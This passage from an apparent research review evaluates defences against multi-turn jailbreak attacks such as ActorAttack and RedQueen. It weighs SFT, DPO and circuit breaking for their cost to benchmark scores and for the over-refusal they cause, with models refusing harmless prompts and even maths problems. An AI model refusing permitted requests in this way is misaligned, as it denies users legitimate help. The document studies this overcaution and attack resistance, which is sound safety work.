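Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after two SFT runs, which they label as using 500 and 1,680 attack dialogues. Each run also included two UltraChat conversations for every attack dialogue. GPT-4o-mini graded the MT-Bench answers.

| Test | Original | 500 dialogues | 1,680 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR under ActorAttack (%) | 78 | 34 | 32 |
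| MMLU (%) | 66.51 | 66.75 | 66.94 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.94 | 75.51 | 73.31 |
| HumanEval (%) | 58.54 | 55.49 | 52.44 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.61 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

After the larger run, the model solved 61 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a drop of 4.6 percentage points, which is beyond the margin of error of about 3.3 points. It also solved 10 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, a drop of 6.1 points, but the margin on such a small test is about 11 points, so this drop could be noise. The MMLU score did not fall, and that test, with about 14,000 questions, is large enough to reveal a loss of much more than one point.

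The first 500 dialogues gave nearly all the protection. The larger run lowered the attack success rate by only 2 more points, while the number of problems the model solved fell by another 29 on GSM8K and another 5 on HumanEval. A developer worried only about ActorAttack would probably do better with the smaller set.

However, the two runs differ in more than the number of attack dialogues. Both pass through the data three times with four conversations per update, so the smaller run updates the model about 1,125 times and the larger one about 3,780 times. The additional loss could come from the attack dialogues, the UltraChat conversations or the longer training.

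### SFT, DPO and circuit breaking

Lu and colleagues ran the same knowledge, mathematics and coding tests on four chat models. Each cell shows the percentage-point change from the original model on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, in that order.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −0.1 / −2.9 / −4.9 | −0.3 / −3.5 / −0.6 | −0.6 / −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 0.0 / −4.3 / −4.3 | −0.6 / +0.3 / −1.2 | −0.1 / −0.3 / −0.6 |
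| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | −1.0 / −3.8 / −7.3 | −1.2 / −2.1 / 0.0 | −0.1 / +1.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Chat | −0.5 / −0.3 / +1.8 | −1.5 / +0.8 / +1.2 | −0.4 / +0.1 / +3.1 |

SFT lowered the mathematics and coding scores of all three smaller models. The average GSM8K loss of 3.6 points is well beyond the margin of about 2 points for three models together. The evidence on coding is weaker, because the three models together solved 27 fewer of 492 HumanEval problems, which is just within the margin for that benchmark. Lu and colleagues write that SFT reduces coding ability by about 20%, but this is Mistral's relative loss (from 57 problems solved to 45), and the other two models lost much less.

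The paper's text also overstates the damage from gradient ascent, which it lists among the methods that severely compromise general ability. In the tables, gradient ascent lowers scores on these tests by at most 2.4 points, which is equivalent to four problems on HumanEval.

After SFT, the 14B model did almost as well on GSM8K as before and slightly better on HumanEval, although it now refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal tests. Circuit breaking also raised over-refusal sharply on all four models but left their abilities almost intact, so over-refusal and lost ability are separate effects. Given the 14B result, refusals probably don't explain why the smaller models got worse at mathematics.

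The comparison of circuit breaking with and without material from SafeMTData is the closest this study comes to a control. Adding the material changed MMLU scores by at most half a point and lowered HumanEval scores by at most two problems. GSM8K scores barely changed on two models and rose by 2 points on Mistral. Adding the material also doubled or tripled refusals on PHTest. The models' abilities may have survived because circuit breaking keeps their representations of ordinary text nearly unchanged.

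When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its mathematics and coding performance fell along with the multi-turn attack success rate (ASR). This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' results for the two amounts of training data they tried.

### A control trained on general data alone

Rahman and colleagues also tested general abilities, again using models trained only on Tulu-Mix as the baseline. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH consists of competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K.

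| Model and training data | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-Mix | 65 | 59 | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| with SafeMTData | 65 | 57 | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| with XGuard-Train | 65 | 59 | 14 | 28 | 36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tulu-Mix | 74 | 70 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| with SafeMTData | 73 | 33 | 19 | 32 | 59 |
| with XGuard-Train | 74 | 63 | 16 | 33 | 58 |

The attack dialogues made little difference to Llama. Training Qwen on SafeMTData cut its GSM8K score by more than half, with nearly 490 fewer problems solved. With XGuard-Train, Qwen solved about 90 fewer, which is also far too large a drop to be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues conclude that XGuard-Train preserves general abilities and describe the trends on Qwen as similar, but this drop contradicts them.

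Qwen's score on the harder MATH test rose from 15% to 19%, so it seems unlikely that the model lost half its mathematical ability. Two other teams trained chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B on SafeMTData and UltraChat and found much smaller GSM8K losses of 4.3 points (Lu and colleagues) and 5.5 points (He and colleagues). Perhaps Rahman and colleagues' model still solved many of the problems but wrote its answers in a form that the scoring program missed. They print no GSM8K answers that would confirm this.

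The amount of Tulu-Mix may also matter. The XGuard-Train model may have been trained on about eight times as much of it as the SafeMTData model, which could have preserved its mathematical ability. But Llama was trained with the same recipe and lost only 2 points with SafeMTData.

We can learn very little from the GPQA scores. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Llama scored 24% with Tulu-Mix alone, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. The rise to 28% with XGuard-Train, which Rahman and colleagues present as an improvement, is within the margin of error.

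The control, Llama trained on Tulu-Mix alone, scored 61% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. With either set of attack dialogues added, Llama scored 80% or 81%. Conversations about weapons and fraud are unlikely to teach that skill, so a fault in the control model or in its HellaSwag run is a more plausible explanation for the gap. A fault in the model would affect every comparison with it.

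### Reasoning models

Lu and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek reasoning models on three harder benchmarks: AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for school students), GPQA, and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems). For the Llama model after SFT, one of their tables gives 40% on AIME and 44.95% on GPQA, and another gives the reverse. Only the first version fits the number of questions. On AIME's 30 problems, 40% is 12 correct answers, but 44.95% is not a whole number. On the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset, 44.95% is 89 correct answers. The DPO scores for this model are swapped in the same way, and the same check shows which are correct.

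| Model and training | AIME (%) | GPQA (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 15,672 |
| SFT | 40.0 | 45.0 | 35.1 | 13,679 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 15,716 |
| Circuit breaking | 46.7 | 47.0 | 40.7 | 15,488 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 53.3 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 11,047 |
| SFT | 46.7 | 49.0 | 36.4 | 13,845 |
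| DPO | 53.3 | 50.0 | 40.1 | 12,064 |
| Circuit breaking | 46.7 | 47.0 | 39.3 | 12,610 |

The Llama model's 10-point drop on AIME amounts to three problems and is within the margin of error of about 25 points. Its 5-point drop on GPQA is also within the margin of error. Still, SFT lowered five of the six scores and raised none, which fits its effect on the smaller chat models. DPO raised some scores and lowered others.

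The AIME results don't support Lu and colleagues' suggestion that shorter outputs might indirectly harm the models' reasoning. After SFT, the Llama model's answers were 13% shorter and the Qwen model's were 25% longer, yet both models solved fewer problems. After training with X-Boundary, the Llama model's answers were 15% shorter, but it solved as many problems as before. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, SFT changed the average length by at most about 5%.

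### Why knowledge scores may hold up

Several teams have found that MMLU scores held steady while GSM8K scores fell. He et al., for example, measured MMLU at 73.3% before SFT on SafeMTData and 73.5% after. None of these teams tested why, so the explanations below are conjecture.

One explanation is that a worked solution can fail at any step. If a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it solves 0.97⁸, or 78%, of such problems. If training lowers the rate per step to 96.5%, it solves 75%, a drop of 3 points, which is about the size of the losses after SFT. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a small change in the model's probabilities affects the score only if a different letter becomes the most likely.

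Another explanation, from *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), is that SFT trains a model on fixed target texts and does not constrain what it does after words it wrote itself. An unusual phrase early in a long answer can therefore lead the model into text unlike anything in the training data. The paper also attributes the loss to target answers that differ in style from the model's own. Its method addresses both problems and recovered part of the lost ability, but it was tested on specialist subjects rather than attack dialogues.

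The style of the target answers can matter because SFT changes a model more when the answers are unfamiliar to it. If the model gives the next target word a probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, so a word with a probability of 0.1 is raised nine times as much as a word with a probability of 0.9. In line with this, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on answers written by language models, including the model's own, did less damage to other tasks than training on the reference answers. The refusals in SafeMTData come from deepseek-chat, so a Llama or Mistral model trained on them is learning from another model's writing.

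The similarity of refusals to one another could also contribute. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that training on very restricted answers, such as yes or no, can make a model worse at writing coherent free text. Refusals are longer than those answers, but they also vary little.

Refusal training can lower multiple-choice scores. In *RAJ-PGA* (2025), a method called DirectRefusal reduced a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, from over 95% to about 60%. A reasoning model normally writes a long text before it picks an answer, so even its multiple-choice scores may depend on that long text.

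### Training recipes

Ren, Lu, Rahman and their colleagues all used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 trains only about 131,000. According to *Finetune Once* (2025), LoRA causes less forgetting than training all the weights directly, so a developer who trained the whole model on the same data might see larger losses.

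| Training run | Learning rate | Passes | Adapter rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Lu and colleagues | 0.0005 | 1 | 16 |
| SFT, Ren and colleagues | 0.0002 | 3 | not given |
| SFT, Rahman and colleagues | 0.0001 | 3 | 8 |
| DPO, Lu and colleagues | 0.00001 | 3 | 8 |
| DPO on Red Queen Guard, Miah and colleagues | 0.00001 | 3 | 4 |

According to research cited in *HyperRepair* (2026), a lower learning rate generally means less forgetting. The number of updates also matters. With common optimisers, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude limit on how far the adapter can move. If both teams used all 1,680 dialogues, the limit is about 0.76 for Ren and colleagues (3,780 updates) and 0.16 for the SFT run of Lu and colleagues (315 updates). Ren and colleagues' limit is almost five times as high, even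 though they used a lower learning rate.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first of these runs lost 4.6 points on GSM8K and the second lost 2.9, as this measure would predict. But DPO lost 3.5 points with a limit of only about 0.02, so the distance can't be the whole explanation. Red Queen Guard's DPO training and MTSA, whose objective restrains each update, left general ability scores almost unchanged, but neither result separates the effect of gentle settings from the effect of the data.

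The mixing ratio may also differ. Miah and colleagues read the ratio in Rahman and colleagues' paper as two attack dialogues for every ordinary conversation, rather than one for every two, and rebuilt the XGuard-Train model with 20,000 attack dialogues and 10,000 Tulu-Mix conversations. If that reading is right, attack dialogues made up two-thirds of the data, and larger side effects would be unsurprising.

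Results can also depend on when in training a model is tested. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), most benchmark scores fell early in training on long reasoning texts and later recovered, so a test after one pass through the data could measure scores at their lowest. Lu and colleagues saw no such recovery on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but their runs were short.

### Losses from fine-tuning itself

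Fine-tuning can damage general ability even when the training data contains no attack dialogues. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on particular skills lowered scores for other abilities, such as following instructions, by 33.2 points on average. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) also reports severe losses of general ability in two 3-billion-parameter chat models after ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as medical calculations.

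Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that forgetting is worse when outsiders fine-tune an open model, because they usually lack its original training data. Ren, Lu and their colleagues lacked this data and used UltraChat instead. Ding and Wang found that synthetic data imitating a model's original instructions preserved more of its abilities than public datasets did.

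So a loss of 3 to 5 points on GSM8K would be unsurprising even without attack dialogues in the training data. But these studies trained models on other tasks with other settings, so they can't show how much of the loss in the safety experiments would have occurred without those dialogues.

A direct test would repeat the training with the attack dialogues replaced by the same number of ordinary five-turn conversations, since leaving them out would shorten the training by a third. Deepseek-chat should also generate the assistant's answers in these conversations, to keep the style of the target answers similar. If GSM8K accuracy fell from 78% to 75% in this control and to 74% with the attack dialogues, fine-tuning itself would account for 3 of the 4 points lost and the attack dialogues for 1.

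GSM8K alone is too small to confirm a one-point difference between two models. If the models' errors were independent, the tester would need more than 14,000 problems, about eleven times as many as the GSM8K test set contains. The tester would also need several training runs of each kind to rule out variation between runs as the cause.

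## Mixing harmless conversations into the training data

Developers usually mix harmless data with the attack dialogues so that the model keeps answering ordinary questions. General conversations have not been enough to prevent over-refusal. Adding borderline-harmless questions reversed about half of the increase in over-refusal on three models, but too many of them can weaken the protection against attacks. Harmless conversations that match the attack dialogues in subject and length look more promising, though there is little evidence about them so far.

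### General conversations

Lu and colleagues mixed two parts general instruction data with one part attack dialogues for SFT and DPO, but average over-refusal still rose on every model. They didn't run either method without the general data, so that data may have prevented a larger rise.

It is unclear whether Lu and colleagues trained their models on any long harmless conversations. UltraChat contains multi-turn conversations, and Miah and colleagues included some in their training set. But Lu and colleagues mention UltraChat only as an example of the instruction data they used, and they don't say how many turns the conversations had. If they kept only the first question and answer of each conversation, every long conversation in their training data was an attack.

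A large share of general data can also fail to prevent over-refusal when the safety data is single-turn. STAIR, a defence that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, uses 50,000 training examples, half of them from the general preference dataset UltraFeedback. When Miah and colleagues tested STAIR, it fully answered only 44.1% of PHTest's harmless prompts, compared with 93.2% for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It refused, for example, to say where to "score" decent sushi for free.

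The content of the harmless data seems to matter more than the amount. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that finds parts of harmful training prompts a model may come to associate with refusal, then builds harmless examples around them. For instance, a prompt about breaking into a bank's computers might lead to a question about how banks protect their customers' accounts. Models trained with 248 such examples balanced safety and helpfulness better than models trained with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Training a Llama 2 model with Alpaca sharply increased its refusals of harmless questions, while training it with the method's examples kept those refusals much lower and still improved safety.

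The Alpaca set was almost 90 times as large, so a shortage of harmless data can't explain its worse result. But Alpaca consists of single instructions, so the effect of adding long harmless conversations remains untested in this comparison.

### Borderline-harmless questions

Lu and colleagues tested adding borderline-harmless questions to the training data for circuit breaking. They sampled 500 questions from OR-Bench-80K, the large collection behind the OR-Bench test, removed any that overlapped with the test, and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. They added the questions and answers to the texts whose representations the training preserves.

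The table shows the effect of adding the questions to a training set that already included single-turn safety data and material from SafeMTData. All figures are percentages.

| Model | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals | ASR under RedQueen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 20.4 → 18.0 | 26.0 → 28.3 | 34.0 → 6.3 | 43.7 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.6 → 14.0 | 27.7 → 18.0 | 36.0 → 11.7 | 52.0 → 35.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
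| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 45.2 → 35.6 | 32.3 → 25.7 | 55.0 → 12.7 | 50.0 → 38.7 | 11.5 → 30.0 |

On average across the four tests, the added questions undid between 50% and 60% of the rise in over-refusal on each model. They had almost no effect on knowledge, mathematics and coding scores.

The improvement was by far the largest on OR-Bench, where adding the questions to the training data reversed about 85% of the rise in refusals on all three models. This is close to a best case, because the training and test questions came from the same source. PHTest is a fairer test because a different team generated its prompts. Refusals on PHTest fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, but even the most improved model, Qwen, still refused more than four times as many prompts as it did before any safety fine-tuning.

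On Qwen, the changes on XSTest and OKTest are both within the margin of error. Lu and colleagues suggest that questions written by a language model don't prepare a model well for tests written by people. They describe the results on the other two models as consistent with this. But Llama's refusals fell by nearly 10 points on both hand-written tests, which is more than chance would explain.

The number of added questions could account for the difference. For their full method, Lu and colleagues chose 500 questions for Llama, 200 for Mistral and 100 for Qwen. If they used the same numbers here, Llama had the most questions and recovered most on XSTest (57% of the rise undone), while Qwen had the fewest and recovered least (17%). Three models are too few to separate the effect of the number of questions from that of other differences between the models.

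Lu and colleagues did not run SFT or DPO with borderline-harmless questions, so these results may not carry over to those methods. Circuit breaking keeps the model's representations of the questions from changing, whereas SFT would train the model to write the helpful answers.

### How much to add

The largest side effect in the table is on Mistral, where adding the borderline-harmless questions raised RedQueen's success rate from 11.5% to 30%. Training on single-turn safety data alone had brought it down to 28%, so the questions removed all the extra protection that the attack dialogues had given. A developer who tested only with ActorAttack would have missed this, because that attack's success rate fell from 15% to 13.5%.

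One possible reason is that RedQueen's user claims to be preventing a crime. Borderline-harmless questions also mention dangerous things for legitimate reasons, so training on them could make the model more willing to accept such a claim. But the other two models show no comparable rise, so the rise may be specific to Mistral or to one training run.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of questions from zero to 500. Over-refusal generally fell as they added more, while the attack success rate (ASR) under multi-turn attacks tended to rise. With 500 questions, the ASR was hardly lower than without any multi-turn defence, unless they added a training term that pushes harmful and harmless representations apart.

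They don't name the model behind this curve. It is probably not Llama, because after they added questions to Llama's training data, apparently also 500, ActorAttack succeeded only 15% of the time. An amount that works well on one model could therefore ruin the defence on another. For Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, they chose only 50 questions.

Adding harmless questions leaves the number of harmful examples unchanged, because each training step in Lu and colleagues' published algorithm draws equal numbers of examples from the harmful set and the set to preserve. The questions replace some of the UltraChat conversations and refusals of harmful requests in the set to preserve, and training on fewer refusals could weaken the defence. The goals of preserving harmless representations and moving harmful ones away may also conflict directly, because the representation of a borderline-harmless question starts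 close to those of harmful texts.

### Who writes the helpful answers

Each added question needs a helpful answer, and GPT-4o's answers may differ in style from those of the model being trained. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* uses the model's own answers instead. The model answers harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look like jailbreaks, four times each. If at least one answer is not a refusal, the prompt stays in the training data with one of the helpful answers as its target.

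This keeps the target text familiar to the model but discards the prompts that most need correcting. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If refusals were equally likely on every prompt, the chance of four in a row would be 0.175⁴, or about 0.1%, and the filter would keep almost everything. It kept 91%, so the model refused about 9% of the prompts all four times. The training data contains no helpful answers to those prompts, although they are the clearest cases of over-refusal. A developer could get the missing answers from another model or from people.

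### Mixing in another preference dataset

Adding data can also weaken a defence without any visible benefit. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B with DPO on Red Queen Guard alone and, separately, on a roughly equal mix of Red Queen Guard and HH-RLHF, with about 11,000 pairs from each. HH-RLHF records which of two answers people preferred in conversations about both ordinary and harmful requests.

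| Training data | ASR under RedQueen (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 55.1 | 34.9 |
| Red Queen Guard | 1.3 | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| Red Queen Guard and HH-RLHF | 26.0 | 55.0 | 36.2 |

Training on Red Queen Guard mixed with HH-RLHF reduced ASR only about a third as much as training on Red Queen Guard alone, and knowledge and chat scores were no better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the people who labelled HH-RLHF relied on their own intuitions rather than a consistent safety standard, and that the goals of the two datasets conflict. The preferred answer in Red Queen Guard is always a refusal, while the preferred answer to a dangerous question in HH-RLHF may only be the less harmful of two bad ones, so training on HH-RLHF can reward some of the behaviour that training on Red Queen Guard penalises.

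This result is a reason for caution about mixing datasets with different standards, but it provides little evidence about adding harmless conversations, because HH-RLHF also contains harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues tried the mix on one model in one ratio. They did not test for over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the model trained on the mix answered more harmless questions than the one trained on Red Queen Guard alone.

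### Harmless prompts in MTSA

MTSA, which scores an answer by how the conversation ends, trains on 1,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful goals in each round. Guo and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from 3,000 they took from UltraChat to preserve the model's general abilities.

Harmless prompts make up 62.5% of each round's starting points, close to the two-thirds in the SFT data of Lu and colleagues. But their share of the training examples could be quite different, because each harmful goal can produce several pairs of answers for training, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many turns follow a harmless prompt.

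The harmless prompts may have kept MTSA's side effects small, but so may the reward, which also favours helpful answers in the attack conversations. Guo and colleagues did not train a version without the harmless prompts, so the effect of those prompts is unknown. Few of the prompts are likely to have resembled attacks, since they came from a general dataset.

### What the mix lets a model learn

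A simple count shows why the length and subject of the harmless conversations could matter. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,680 attack dialogues, the size of SafeMTData, with a refusal at turn five of each. (In the real set, the refusals come at different turns, but the average dialogue is about five turns long.) The developer adds 3,360 harmless conversations, in which the assistant always helps. If a share q of those reach turn five, then

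share of refusals among turn-five answers = 1,680 ÷ (1,680 + 3,360q)

If none of the harmless conversations reach turn five, the share is 100%, and a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever a conversation gets that far. The share falls to 67% if a quarter of them reach it and to 33% if all of them do. Longer harmless conversations therefore make length a much poorer guide to when the model should refuse.

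If all 3,360 harmless conversations are about gardening, travel and homework, every turn-five answer on a sensitive topic in the training data is still a refusal. The model could then fit the data by refusing at turn five whenever the topic is sensitive, without considering what the user wants. The mix in the table therefore includes some harmless conversations on the same sensitive topics as the attacks.

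| Harmless conversations reaching turn five | Of these, on sensitive topics | Refusals among all turn-five answers | Refusals among turn-five answers on sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 840 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 3,360 | 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 3,360 | 336 | 33% | 83% |
| 3,360 | 1,680 | 33% | 50% |

These percentages measure how well a crude rule fits the training data. They don't predict refusal rates, because a model may learn a better rule even when the crude one works.

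The count also suggests that a small number of well-chosen conversations could have a large effect. Treat each turn-five answer on a sensitive topic as a choice between refusing and helping, and let p be the share of refusals. A model that knows only the topic and the turn number does best by giving refusal the probability p. Its average training loss, in bits, is then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

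When p is 100%, the loss is zero, so training doesn't push the model to learn anything beyond the crude rule. With 336 harmless conversations on sensitive topics, p is 83% and the loss is 0.65 bits. With 1,680, the loss reaches its maximum of 1 bit. So the first 336 conversations, a tenth of the harmless data, produce about two-thirds of the maximum pressure to learn a better rule. The model can reduce this loss by using the user's request to decide how to respond, although with so few examples it could also memorise them.

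### Harmless conversations on sensitive topics

Miah and colleagues trained on conversations of this kind. They started with 600 OR-Bench-80K questions that a language model had confirmed as safe to answer. For each one, they generated up to three earlier exchanges that lead gradually to the question. The resulting conversation resembles an attack dialogue, but the last request is harmless and the assistant answers it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the target answers and the reasoning about the user's intent that the model should produce before answering.

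The harmless conversations of Miah and colleagues are the closest to topic-matched harmless dialogues in the studies described so far. The limited-help examples of He and colleagues come from conversations that later turned harmful, so they don't include users whose purpose stays harmless to the end. Miah and colleagues' conversations are still only loosely matched to the attacks. The attack topics came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and no harmless conversation is paired with a particular attack. The harmless conversations also have at most four turns, which makes them a little shorter than a typical attack dialogue in SafeMTData.

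Training had two stages, and the 600 conversations were used only in the second. The first stage was SFT on attack dialogues and general conversations. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers at each point in a conversation and training favoured those with above-average scores. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Stage | Average multi-turn ASR | PHTest prompts answered in full | XSTest prompts answered in full |
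|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| After SFT | 29.0 | 85.8 | 94.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

SFT with general conversations reduced full answers on PHTest by 7.4 points. The second stage recovered nearly all of this loss, about 150 of the 2,077 prompts, and also halved the attack success rate. A developer would normally expect fewer refusals to come with some loss of protection, as in Lu and colleagues' dose experiment, so an improvement on both measures is encouraging.

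However, the second stage changed the training objective as well as the data. Refusing a harmless request scored −1, the same as giving a harmful answer, while a useful and harmless answer scored up to +1. Refusing also scored −1 when the conversation had become suspicious but the latest question was still safe to answer. This scoring could have reduced over-refusal even without the 600 conversations. Miah and colleagues don't report results for a second stage without them, so we can't tell how much the conversations helped.

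The PHTest result also has the same weakness as the circuit-breaking result, because both PHTest and the added conversations rely on machine-written questions. XSTest doesn't resolve this, because scores on it never fell below the original model's. Miah and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B and reduced its average multi-turn ASR from 77% to 13.8%, but they report over-refusal only for Llama.

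The over-refusal tests used single questions, so it is still unknown whether the model answers a harmless question about a poisoning when it comes at the fifth turn of a conversation. An analysis of the model's reasoning gives a partial answer. Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation it finds in the conversation. In attacks, it found at least one in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while in harmless conversations the rate stayed near zero throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the model did not treat a conversation's length as a warning sign.

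Miah and colleagues go further and conclude that the model responds to manipulation rather than to sensitive topics. The comparison supports this only if the harmless conversations were about sensitive topics. They describe those conversations only as benign, and the general dialogues in their training data were on non-sensitive topics. If the harmless conversations in this analysis were also on non-sensitive topics, the model could have told the two groups apart by topic alone.

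### Testing the effect of matched conversations

None of these teams compared two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training data included harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. A developer could make such conversations by keeping the first four exchanges of an attack dialogue and replacing the harmful fifth message with a harmless one. For example, after four questions about a historical poisoning, the user in the attack dialogue would ask how to poison someone without being caught, while the user in the harmless one would ask how investigators detected the poison. The two conversations would have the same length, subject and history, so only the last message would indicate whether to refuse.

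Some of these histories would make even a harmless last question look suspicious, so people would need to check the pairs. Miah and colleagues had two annotators decide whether the model should help, help with limits or refuse at 200 points in their training conversations. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and their agreement with Claude's labels was just over 0.8. People can therefore label such conversations quite consistently, though agreement may be lower on harmless conversations about sensitive topics.

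The developer would then train four copies of the same model with SFT. Each would get the same 1,680 attack dialogues, plus its own set of 3,360 harmless examples. The first copy would get single everyday questions; the second, five-turn everyday conversations; the third, single borderline-harmless questions; and the fourth, half matched conversations and half five-turn everyday ones. The conversations contain more text than the single questions, so the developer should also give each copy the same number of training updates.

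If the second copy refused fewer harmless questions at turn five than the first, long conversations would be useful whatever their subject. If the fourth did better than both the second and the third, matching both subject and length would be worth the extra work. The tests should include harmless questions asked on their own and late in a conversation.

They should also include several kinds of attack. Matched conversations teach the model to keep helping after a history that looks like the start of an attack, which an attacker could exploit. The jump in RedQueen's success rate on Mistral shows that harmless data can make a model more vulnerable to one attack while results against ActorAttack still look good.

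## Why harmless questions are refused, and training that separates them from harmful ones

There are two main explanations for over-refusal. One is that training links refusal to features that harmful and harmless requests share, such as words, objects and actions. The other, from Lu and colleagues, is that the model's representations of the two kinds of request overlap, so training that changes one also changes the other. Both could be true, since shared content is likely why the representations overlap. The first explanation suggests improving the training data, while the second suggests changing the training objective.

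### Shared features

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues reported an early case of this problem in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with no previous chat training, on 20,000 general instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. About 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much safer. With 2,000, only one training example in eleven was about safety, but the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Its general benchmark scores hardly changed. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest, but did not test this.

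*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests the idea more directly. GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each harmful training request, and the paper calls the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes only the wording, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop several. At level 3, the filing cabinet request became a question about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

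The table shows the percentage of these questions that two models refused before and after safety training. The Llama 3 model is an "uncensored" version that rarely refuses. The Llama 2 model received a variant of SFT in which each target refusal follows a few words of compliance. Harmful examples had 20% of the weight in training, and harmless ones the other 80%.

| Question | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
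|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

After training, both models refused level 3 questions much less often than the original triggers. With about 250 questions per row, the difference is far too large to be chance. Changing only the wording had almost no effect on the refusal rate. The models therefore seem to have linked refusal to the objects and actions in the training requests more than to particular words.

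Part of the decline on Llama 2 predates training. The model already refused the triggers more often than the level 3 questions, probably because the triggers sound more suspicious. Training raised refusals by 45 percentage points on the triggers, 47 on level 2 and 29 on level 3, so the effect was smaller only on level 3. A useful control would be to test the models on triggers from harmful requests they had not seen in training. If they refused those just as often, training would have made them more likely to refuse such questions in general.

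Changing the harmless training data gives better evidence. When the Llama 3 model trained on helpful answers to questions based on the triggers, it refused 21% of the ordinary questions in a test set called Koala. It refused 55% when trained on level 2 questions instead, and 60% with level 3 questions. Dropping a single detail from the harmless examples more than doubled refusals. But the version trained on the more closely matched trigger questions complied with 8% of the harmful requests in another test, compared with about 4% for the other two versions.

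Features shared with harmful requests don't explain every refusal. When the same Llama 3 model was trained on Alpaca's general instructions instead, it refused 96% of GSM8K's maths problems, which have almost nothing in common with requests for help with a crime. The paper points out that terms such as "drop" and "execute" are ambiguous in database questions, but such ambiguity hardly arises in school arithmetic. That model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything unlike its harmless training examples.

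Matched data did not fully solve the problem either. According to the paper's text, it brought refusals below their original level, but in its table the trained Llama 3 model refused more often than the original on all five harmless tests. On hard OR-Bench questions, its refusal rate rose from 17% to 59%.

### Overlapping representations

Lu and colleagues argue that models trained with existing methods never learn an exact boundary between harmful texts and harmless ones on the same subjects. This could cause over-refusal in circuit breaking, for example, which changes the direction of the model's representations of harmful answers. If the representation of a helpful answer about the harmful effects of meth points in almost the same direction as those of harmful answers, the training will probably change it too.

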